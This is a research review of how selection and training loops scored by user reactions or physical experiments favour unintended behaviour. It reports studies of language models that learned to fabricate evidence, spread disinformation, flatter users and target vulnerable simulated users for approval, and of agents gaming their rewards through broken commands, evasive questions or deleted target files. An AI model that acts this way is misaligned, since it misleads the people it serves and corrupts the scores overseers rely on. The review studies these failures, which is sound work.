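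They also had far more selection than most live loops. The outer loop could act on 1,000 learners after every step, and the score differences in the game were large. By contrast, Kuaishou's agent completed five rounds in eight days, and YouTube's winning changes raised its metrics by a few hundredths of a percent. With so little selection, a system could go a long time without pursuing an incentive that has been revealed in Krueger and colleagues' sense.

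The effect of selection also depends on what is copied. Population-based training copies a learner's weights, so the copies inherit any behaviour the learner has picked up. YouTube's loop passes on configurations and trains a new network for each, so a behaviour stored in one network's weights disappears with that network. Selection can favour that behaviour only through some feature of the configuration that tends to produce it, such as the reward formula.

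Finally, each learner in the basic tests had its own environment and got the full benefit of its investment. Candidates in a live program search often take turns with one shared population of customers. If a candidate gets one short trial, its effects on customers carry over to the next candidate, much as in context swapping. Longer trials remove this protection. In the game, keeping the environment for three steps is enough for a candidate to gain by cooperating.

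Similarity between successive programs may remove it too. Program search builds new candidates from successful ones, so the next program to meet the same customers is often closely related to the last one. By the formula above, cooperation wins even in single-step trials if *r* is greater than one half, meaning that cooperators follow other cooperators much more often than defectors do. Engineers could test this without users by having a program search write programs that play the game, keeping the state of the game from one trial to the next, and varying the length of each trial and how closely successive candidates are related.

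## What selection on people's reactions favours

A language model that writes sales pitches or answers questions has many ways to raise a score that depends on people's reactions. If the score rises but people are no better off, there are three possible explanations. The metric may be poor, accurately recording a reaction, such as a click, that nobody wanted for its own sake. The candidate may have changed the people whose reactions are scored, which is a case of auto-induced distributional shift. Or the candidate may have distorted the measurement by deceiving the people who supply the score or exploiting the software that records it.

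### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, the model wrote a pitch for an electronics product from its Amazon description. In the election task, it wrote a short speech from a congressional candidate's biography. In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article to attract likes. The prompts always told the model to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing.

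The audience consisted of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o mini from short biographies. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model wrote two versions of each text, and every character read both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways:

- Rejection fine-tuning keeps the version that most characters chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and trains the model to produce more like it.
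- Text feedback does the same, and also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two versions.

Rejection fine-tuning is one round of the selection that program search repeats many times, except that it changes a model's weights instead of a program's code.

El and Zou measured success by having each trained model compete with its untrained version and recording how far its share of the audience's choices exceeded 50%. They measured misbehaviour by having GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about every text. For sales pitches, the question was based on American law against deceptive trade practices. For disinformation, it was whether the text contained any figure that was not in the source. Other questions covered populist language and encouragement of unsafe acts.

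The paper's abstract lists 6.3% more sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 7.5% more engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation, and a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. Only the engagement pairing comes from a single training run, whereas the table compares gains and harms within the same run.

| Task, model and method | Gain in share (points) | Harm | Before | After | Relative change |
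|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.3 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.1 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +2.4 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
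| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The "sales" are also market shares, because every character had to buy one of two products. A seller could gain a customer only by taking one from its rival, so total sales did not rise.

### How much of the gain came from falsehood

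The large percentage increases start from small numbers. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is from about 23 of 1,024 pitches raising a concern to about 27. That difference is 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7, so it could easily be chance. The 188.6% rise is from 17 posts to 49, which is about four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. Some of the falsehoods were minor. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material, and one post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

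These counts also limit how much of the models' success can be attributed to falsehood. Even if every flagged pitch from the Llama model trained with text feedback had won over the entire audience, those pitches would have accounted for only 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain in its share. For the Qwen model's posts, the limit is 2.4 points out of 7.5. Most of the gain must have come from texts that the test did not flag, which may have done better because they were livelier.

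The training itself may also have made the models less careful. Suppose a share *p* of texts contain a falsehood, and a false text beats an honest one with probability *w*. If selection keeps the better of each independently written pair, the share among the winners is

*p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*w* − 1).

Even if false texts always win, one round of selection can at most double their share. For the Qwen model's posts, selection could have raised disinformation from 1.66% to 3.3%, but the trained model reached 4.79%. The excess could be due to sampling error, or to the model becoming less faithful to its source in general. Qwen's sales pitches also suggest the second explanation, since misrepresentation rose with almost no gain in sales. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen texts would separate this general effect from the effect of selection, but El and Zou compared their trained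 models only with untrained ones and with each other.

The harms also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models again won more choices, and misrepresentation and populism again rose on average. But average disinformation in the election speeches did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

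El and Zou also tested the Llama model's sales pitches on people. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the share the simulation had predicted. This is good evidence that the pitches' appeal carried over to people, though the choices were not fully independent because only 38 people made them. It doesn't show that the false claims appealed to them. Participants also risked no money and had no product to compare with its description afterwards. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrication.

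Simulated readers may be less reliable on other tasks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cautions against trusting them and instead fits models to real clicks, including clicks from randomized headline tests at the news site Upworthy. Its surrogate model avoids that problem but still predicts clicks, and what people click on may not benefit them.

### Longer training against a simulated juror

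In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) applied more pressure and used a task that made fabrication easier to identify. Their models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. Another language model played the juror and reported its belief in a conviction after each of three exchanges. The reward was almost entirely the change in that belief.

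After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the smaller prosecutor model moved a sceptical juror's belief by 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.49 before training. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. It also fabricated claims in tasks it wasn't trained on, in which a seller persuades someone to view a house and a nutritionist advises a patient.

Fabrication and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in belief, after adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so training could strengthen whichever ones the model happened to use. This supports the third explanation more directly than the sales experiment does, because the juror's belief was the score and false evidence was associated with higher scores.

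Selection can favour a false claim even when the model does not identify it as false. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their fabricated claims were true, later versions labelled fewer of the same fabrications as false than earlier versions did. Training the models to spot fabrications made them almost perfect at the test but barely changed how many misleading tactics they used. Penalizing those tactics cut their number by more than half, but persuasion then improved much less.

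Such changes do not appear in every experiment. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of online reinforcement learning. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that models reliably learned to manipulate simulated users for approval. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. An average over all users could hide this, because 98% of the conversations would look normal.

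### Misconduct without selection for success

Judging whether selection causes misbehaviour requires knowing how often models misbehave without it. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents, built on 13 leading models, that ran competing vending machines in a simulation. Each agent started with $500 and instructions to run the business profitably, which did not mention honesty. The study did not train the agents on their results or create new ones from the most profitable.

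A language model classified the emails, and ordinary software checked factual claims against the simulator's records. Of all the emails, 12.6% (8.9 to 16.6) contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. All 20 simulated years had such emails. With classifiers from two other companies, the figures were 11.5% and 10.4%. So misconduct appears without selection for success in that setting, though the instruction to make a profit was still a form of pressure, and the models' earlier training may have rewarded success in other tasks.

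About 65% of the flagged emails made false factual claims, mostly about past payments or deliveries, and many of these claims may have been careless. Among the 131 such emails with a readable summary of the agent's reasoning, the main classifier found no confirmed intent to deceive. Agents rarely checked their facts just before writing, although they could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank ledger. However, the summaries may leave out some intentions. In 69 emails that looked innocent, the reasoning showed knowing misrepresentation.

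An agent that had recently received a dishonest or collusive email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, and low stock multiplied the odds by 1.58. The odds fell by about 10% with each simulated month. More capable models did not behave better or worse than weaker ones.

With a background rate like this, a search already has misleading candidates to select. By the formula above, if 12.6% of candidates mislead people and each beats an honest rival 60% of the time, their share rises to only 14.8% after one round but to about half after ten. This assumes that new candidates inherit the tactic, that the search keeps the better of each pair, and that nothing else penalizes the tactic. If misleading candidates win only half the time, their share does not grow.

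*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a program search, because its agents rewrote their own written strategy and left the model unchanged. The agents bid for contracts from a simulated client that saw only their public statements. Before any rewriting, and without permission to deceive, each model made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. After one revision based on a bidding session, the models' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose by 12 to 20 percentage points across all six models.

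Most of the deception was there from the start, and the revision intensified it. The experiment doesn't show that lying was necessary to win. When Ying and colleagues steered the revision towards honesty, the agent using Gemini won every bid, although it still made more than five false claims per session. The client never saw any work delivered, so bidders kept their wins even if they had promised too much.

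### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

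OpenAI trained the update with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals with different weights. One new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also suspected that the model's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

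Before release, the update generally scored well on offline tests, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company had to decide whether their impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

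By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Training had optimized the model partly for users' ratings, but this was not an evolutionary search, because people chose which version to release and no loop generated further versions from the results. A program search that used the same A/B metrics would probably also have chosen the sycophantic version, because the testers' doubts did not affect those metrics. The search would then have used that version as a parent for the next candidates. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such doubts even when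 A/B tests look good.

The episode mainly supports the poor-metric explanation. Users presumably meant their ratings, but people can like an answer that doesn't serve them well. In its account, the company did not report measuring whether users themselves changed.

### Hearts and farewells

Meta tested a similar signal more systematically. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reaction that people can add to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. About one reply in a thousand gets one. The team trained a surrogate model on a million past replies to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama model that gave different weights to its predictions. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety.

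| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered about a million prompts from real users. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and past replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version began to end conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. The two versions trained to get hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

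The farewells explain little of the gain. If a reply with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such replies by two percentage points should raise hearts by only about 2%, but they rose by 28%. The rest probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed throughout. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

This is the strongest evidence for the poor-metric explanation, because the hearts came from real people in a randomized test while a separate score for helpfulness fell. The metric had looked sound beforehand because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return in the second week, and the surrogate's predictions correlated at 0.95 with live results across ten earlier models. But nobody had trained those ten models to earn hearts, so the correlation might not hold for models trained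 that way.

### Continual updating from live behaviour

Meta's experiment was a single round, but Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, repeats the cycle as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version of its Composer model, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs a set of tests before releasing the next version. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

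Two forms of gaming appeared. In the first, training favoured broken commands on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Composer issues commands to read files or run programs, and the training system originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so those examples could not lower its reward. Engineers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. This is the clearest case of a candidate misleading the measurement, and it deceived no one, since users saw the failures even though the score left out their reactions.

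In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The number of edits would have fallen steeply if engineers had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. The data were accurate but the reward formula was flawed, so this case belongs with the poor metrics.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users who need working code will object. This argument is reasonable for coding, where a bad edit soon causes trouble, but it applies less well to flattery, which users may enjoy. Objections also help only if the system records them, and it failed to record them for the broken commands.

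*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) makes the related argument that training a video recommender on signals from real users reduces gaming of a learned reward model. In its live tests, training on those signals raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on the reward model. But watch time measures engagement, so the comparison cannot show whether viewers were better served. YouTube's loop goes further by proposing changes to the reward formula.

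Similar loops can work on text without any training. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) gives the prompts for one that improves advertising copy. A language model is asked to write five alternatives that "would perform better" on a chosen engagement metric, then to work out what drives higher scores from a list ranked by a predictive model. The opening prompt includes instructions to use different angles and keep to about the same length, but none about accuracy.

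### Evidence that people change

None of the live systems measured lasting changes in their users, and the simulated audiences were unlikely to reveal any. Dorothy, for example, judges each pitch with no memory of earlier products that disappointed her. The best evidence on lasting changes comes from experiments on people that did not use a search loop.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, some discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who used a sycophantic model expressed weaker prosocial intentions, but they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

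The experiments measured intentions, which may fade or never lead to action. Still, they show how changing people could raise a later score. If flattery makes users return more often, a loop scored on return visits will favour it, as long as the visits fall within the trial.

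## Physical experiments as the score

People may change in response to the programs that a search tries on them, and may reward a program that misleads them, but chips and chemicals do not. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls nature honest because it does not try to deceive experimenters. Loops that score candidates by physical experiment therefore help separate the effects of real-world feedback from those of a human audience. In the 1990s, such loops produced electronic circuits that nobody had planned.

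### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit directly on a chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can rewrite. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the function and connections of every cell in a ten-by-ten corner of the chip.

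The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock or a capacitor. Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task impossible. The tones' periods were about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds a cell takes to respond.

To score a candidate, the equipment loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. If *i*ₜ is the total for burst *t*, the score was

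(1/10) × | *k*₁ × (sum of *i*ₜ over the 1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ × (sum of *i*ₜ over the 10 kHz bursts) |.

This score rewards any consistent difference between the two tones, in either direction. Thompson chose the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. With both constants set to 1, small measurement effects gave these circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them. Earlier attempts had failed because the score recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements.

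The search ran for 5,000 generations of 50 candidates and took two to three weeks. Scoring took nearly all of that time, since 250,000 tests of five seconds each take about 14 days. The final circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages with no visible delay.

Thompson then froze cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. The working part of the circuit had only 32 cells. A few of them had no connected path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. Its output began to flicker when he heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, and again when he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows.

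The original paper reports that the circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree range the chip had been exposed to during the search, which did not select for working outside that range. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes that Joel Lehman and colleagues gathered from researchers, gives a more dramatic account, in which the circuit worked only at the laboratory's specific temperature.

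The circuit also depended on its location on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region, the best candidate's score fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations of search to recover perfect performance. He proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well.

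### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

A few years later, Paul Layzell built a board on which software could connect components through a matrix of switches. He used a genetic algorithm to search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports that the target frequency was 25 kHz and that the search could use ten transistors but no capacitors, which normally provide the timing.

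The equipment measured each circuit's output 20 times over two milliseconds. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

*a* + *k* × (*f*_min / *f*_max) × (*f*_target − |*f*_target − *f*|),

where *a* is the average amplitude, *f* the average frequency, *f*_min and *f*_max the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and *k* a constant. The second term is largest when the frequency is steady and on target. Layzell added the first term because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based on frequency gave the search nothing to build on. But this term also rewarded circuits that amplified noise.

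Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up and amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and the signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuit board's metal tracks, connected to an open switch, acted as the aerial. Layzell had supplied the transistors as building blocks, but the search could use anything electrically connected to them.

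A simulator would have missed both tricks because it contains only the effects its programmers put in. In a standard model of Thompson's chip, cells are logic gates that pass ones and zeros along wires, so a cell with no path to the output cannot affect it. Someone simulating an oscillator would have no reason to include radio waves from the next desk. Bird and Layzell simulated one of the successful oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, and the simulated version did not oscillate. They concluded that simulating the evolution of a new kind of sensor is practically impossible, because the programmer has to specify beforehand how the device and its surroundings can interact.

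A search can also exploit flaws in a simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes simulated swimming creatures that twitched small body parts very fast. The simulator's calculation errors built up with each twitch and propelled the creatures at impossible speeds. Physical trials rule out gains from simulator errors, but their results may depend on the surroundings, such as a neighbour's computer.

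### Bostrom's argument about tools

These experiments are well known in AI safety partly because the philosopher Nick Bostrom cited evolved hardware when discussing tool AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom takes such cases to show that even a simple search can meet a formal criterion in a way its user neither expected nor intended. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* retells the radio story and notes that Bostrom alludes to it.

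According to *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, an online discussion of that part of the book, he also seemed to argue more broadly that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, which would give powerful tools the same dangerous features as agents. The discussion includes the objection that tools seem safer because they are more transparent, and that nobody expects an agent to emerge inside a modern constraint solver, a program that searches for values that meet a list of conditions.

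The circuits are good evidence that a search can find unintended solutions, but poor evidence that it can turn into an agent. The radio circuits used signals from the room without changing anything in the room to improve their score. Layzell's algorithm followed the same rules throughout for copying and altering circuit descriptions. Any danger of the kind Bostrom had in mind would come from a far more capable search that could work out how to change its own circumstances.

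### The cycle of a self-driving laboratory

Thompson could afford 250,000 trials because each took five seconds. Experiments in chemistry and biology usually take much longer, so a loop has to choose them more carefully. King defines a self-driving laboratory as a system that selects, executes and analyses physical experiments by itself within a defined domain. Its cycle has five steps:

1. A model trained on earlier results predicts how possible experiments will turn out, and the system chooses one that looks promising or informative.
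2. Software turns the choice into a protocol, with exact quantities and commands for each machine.
3. Robots carry out the protocol.
4. Instruments measure the result.
5. The system updates its model with the result and chooses again.

A self-driving laboratory needs automated equipment, and its results must also determine what the equipment does next. In program search terms, the experiment is the candidate, the measurement is its real-world score, and the model is a surrogate.

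King traces the design to Eve, a robot system for early drug discovery that appeared in 2015. Eve screened compounds, learned from the results and picked the next ones to test. Its predecessor, Adam, studied the genes of baker's yeast. Adam represented rival hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them and revised their probabilities. King, whose team built both systems, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles. Eve is closer to program search than Adam because it looked for good options rather than true explanations.

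### A robot that learns from its experiments

Language models have made it easier to write protocols as an experiment unfolds. *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prepares chemical solutions with a robot arm, a depth camera, an electronic balance and a water-quality meter. To bring a solution to a pH of about 5, a language model reads the latest measurements, chooses one of 11 types of action and sets the details, such as how much acid to pour. A safety gate then checks that the command is well formed, suits the current stage of the experiment and is physically feasible. For example, it blocks the arm from picking up the pH meter while the gripper holds a test tube.

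After each trial, another component stores lessons for later trials, including settings that worked, useful procedures and reasons why the gate blocked an action. One lesson might be to add about 8 g of acid if a solution starts at pH 7.74. For each new trial, LabEvolver retrieves the lessons that best match the goal and starting conditions. The language model's weights and the program code never change, so LabEvolver searches over settings and advice.

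The table compares single runs with and without stored lessons for three language models, all aiming for pH 5 on the real equipment.

| Language model | Additions of reagent, without → with lessons | Seconds, without → with | Blocked actions, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 → 2 | 872 → 652 | 2 → 0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 7 → 2 | 2,311 → 609 | 15 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 → 3 | 1,317 → 1,145 | 1 → 0 |

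Every figure improved, but about four-fifths of the total time saved came from the Qwen model, whose run without lessons had gone badly. Each setting was run only once, so a repeat could give quite different results. Lessons also helped on a harder task, in which the system had to reach a target pH and a target electrical conductivity together. There, lessons from related tasks cut the number of additions from 21 to 11 and the time by 55%.

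LabEvolver also tunes the program that controls the robot's pouring. Two settings control how fast the robot's wrist turns, and a third determines how early it stops before reaching the target weight. The system adjusted these settings over 40 practice pours. When it poured 20 g of water, its average error was 0.083 g, compared with 0.133 g for a controller that people had tuned by hand, and it took 11 seconds instead of 20. Each average comes from only three pours, and the errors varied too much to show that LabEvolver was more accurate. The system also adapted its settings to different amounts of water, sugar solution and olive oil, and 41 of 43 further pours were within 0.2 g of the target, which is stronger evidence of its accuracy.

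Wang and colleagues also report that stored lessons raised LabEvolver's success rate on 500 household tasks to 91.4%, compared with 76.2% for a standard method without them. The tasks were simulated in ALFWorld, so the results are evidence that the memory works but not that the robot handles liquids well.

A loop that improves its own equipment also changes its evaluator. Suppose a pouring program always delivers half a gram too much, and the system learns that a solution needs 8 g of acid when it actually received 8.5 g. Once the loop corrects the pouring program, the same recipe delivers 8 g and gives a different pH, so it may now fail even if it scored well before. Scores from before and after the correction are comparable only if the system records what the equipment really did.

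### Rewriting the code that moves a robot

HexaAnything goes further by having a programming agent rewrite robot code between rounds of trials. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way for coding agents to improve through physical experience, although most of the paper's results come from simulations.

In one set of simulated tasks, the programming agent reads records of failed attempts and edits the robot's tools, which are programs for actions such as picking up and placing an object. The same evaluator then scores the new version. Over two rounds of revision, the success rate rose from 0% to 80% for folding a shirt, from 0% to 100% for a button-pressing task, and from 40% to 100% for pouring from a vase, although the vase rate fell to 0% after the first round.

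The folding result comes from only five test cases. In three of them, the person who chose where the robot should grip had consulted data from the same source as the official check. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the test without that help. The final tool succeeded in three of the five original cases and in four of five new ones.

HexaAnything also carries out experiments in a simulated physics laboratory called PhyBench. In one run, the agent measured the stiffness of a spring by planning five load levels, placing weights on a tray with a simulated robot arm, reading a ruler in the camera images and fitting a line to the readings. It estimated 24.82 newtons per metre, and the true value was 25.16. With GPT-6 Astra as its language model, HexaAnything produced valid measurements in all 30 runs across three experiments, with average errors between 0.8% and 2.3%. The agent did everything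 that a physical experiment would require, but none of these results counts as a real-world score because the experiments were simulated.

In the physical experiments, a two-armed robot attempted seven tabletop tasks three times each. It succeeded every time on five of them, including unscrewing a bottle cap and playing tic-tac-toe against a person. It completed the other two, tossing blocks into a bowl and folding clothes, only once each. Three successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability, since a robot that succeeds only 37% of the time would still get three in a row about 5% of the time.

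The tossing tool is the best example of a loop that learned from physical trials. The first versions opened the gripper at a preset time. Joint records showed that the arm lagged its commands by about a quarter of a second, so the programming agent tied the release to the arm's measured position instead. The operator then recorded a video of a person throwing, and the agent wrote an overhand throw from it. On its first trial, this version drove a wrist joint to its limit. The team later rejected two other versions, one because the arm could not keep up with it and the other because the operator thought its high throw was worse. In the final tests, 14 of 18 blocks landed in the bowl.

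The operator's judgement was part of the score, and the tools stayed fixed while the robot carried out a task. Within those limits, this was program search with live trials on physical equipment, where a bad throw can damage the robot's arm or hit someone nearby.

### Sealed trials and lasting effects

Thompson's experiment shows that a real-world score is not enough to turn a search into an agent. Every score came from a physical chip, but the equipment reset the chip before each trial to clear anything the previous circuit had left behind, and no arrangement of the cells could damage it. A bad candidate therefore wasted five seconds and was not supposed to affect the next one. The search took place in the territory, in Wentworth's sense, but it closely fits Demski's description of selection because the trials were independent and only the final circuit mattered.

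Under the causal definition, however, the search was an agent with respect to the voltage on one pin. When Thompson moved the population to another region of the chip, the same strings of bits had different effects, and the search adapted to them. This isn't worrying, because each circuit's influence on its score ended with its trial, so the search had no way to gain from lasting changes to anything else.

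Decades earlier, Gordon Pask had solved a similar problem with an electrochemical "ear". Bird and Layzell describe the 1958 device as a dish of iron sulphate solution with electrodes in it. Electric current made threads of iron grow between the electrodes, and threads that carried no current dissolved. Pask rewarded good behaviour by supplying more current, which let the threads grow further. After about half a day of training, the dish could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. The dish was never reset, so each trial started from the threads that earlier trials had left, and an early mistake could affect everything that followed. Training it was therefore a control problem rather than a selection problem like Thompson's.

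A trial's effects can also carry over to later trials when the score comes entirely from software. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a search that scored programs by comparing their output with target files. One program deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to it and all competing programs. So a loop can have either a real-world score or carry-over without the other.

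| Loop | Source of the score | What can outlast a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone circuit | Voltage on a real chip | Nothing intended, because of the reset |
| Pask's ear | A person's judgement of a real device | Iron threads |
| Search that compared output with target files | Files on a computer | Missing files |
| LabEvolver | Balance and water-quality meter | Stored lessons, and any wear or drift in the equipment |
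| HexaAnything's tossing tool | Joint records and an operator's judgement | Revised code, and any wear or damage to the arm |

LabEvolver combines both kinds of problem. Within a trial, it cannot take acid back out of the beaker, so each addition limits what it can do next. Each new trial starts with an empty beaker, so those limits don't carry over. The stored lessons persist across trials, but they don't change the chemistry of the next one.

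A reset removes only the effects that experimenters anticipated. Some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, and others worked only while an oscilloscope was attached. One circuit would not start unless the software set its switches in the original order, probably because that order left a particular electrical charge on the board. If experimenters can overlook influences on a trial, they can also overlook effects that the trial leaves behind. Even Thompson's reset did not control temperature, so a circuit that used more power could have left the chip slightly warmer for the next one. The effect was probably small, because the final circuit tolerated changes in temperature well.

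In a shared laboratory, many more things can carry over between runs, such as residue in tubing, half-used reagents and instruments that have drifted. A candidate can then gain an advantage by lowering its rivals' scores. Suppose two recipes, A and B, would each yield 100 units in clean equipment, but A leaves a residue that reduces the next run's yield by 10. If the laboratory alternates between them, A always follows B and scores 100, while B always follows A and scores 90. Selection then favours A because of its residue. If the laboratory picks the recipe for each run at random, both follow A half the time and average 95, so A loses its advantage even though the residue still lowers both scores.

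## Evolving agents by what they do in an environment

A circuit or a chemical recipe can disturb later trials only through physical side effects, such as a warm chip or residue in a tube. In some program searches, the candidates can do far more because each is an agent in the sense common in the AI industry. Such an agent is a program that sends a task to a language model, lets the model use tools such as a command line or a web browser, and returns the results to the model, repeating this until the model signals that the task is finished. The evaluator gives the agent a set of tasks and counts how many it completes.

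In such a search, it is easy to confuse whether the candidate acts with whether the loop that selects candidates acts. A candidate acts if it changes things around it while it works, and the loop acts if it adapts to the effects candidates have on the world. For example, a checkout page takes no actions, but a loop that tests pages on live shoppers adapts to what they buy. A coding agent may run dozens of commands for a single task, while the loop that selects it adapts only to results on a stored set of programming exercises.

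### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to real software, so the search tests each change instead.

The search starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The language model behind the agent never changes. The search alters the code around it, which includes the tools, the prompts and the order of work. Each of the 80 rounds produces one new agent:

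1. The loop draws a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code. The result is a new agent.
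4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, SWE-bench, an agent that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.
5. The loop archives every agent that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent, and discards the rest.

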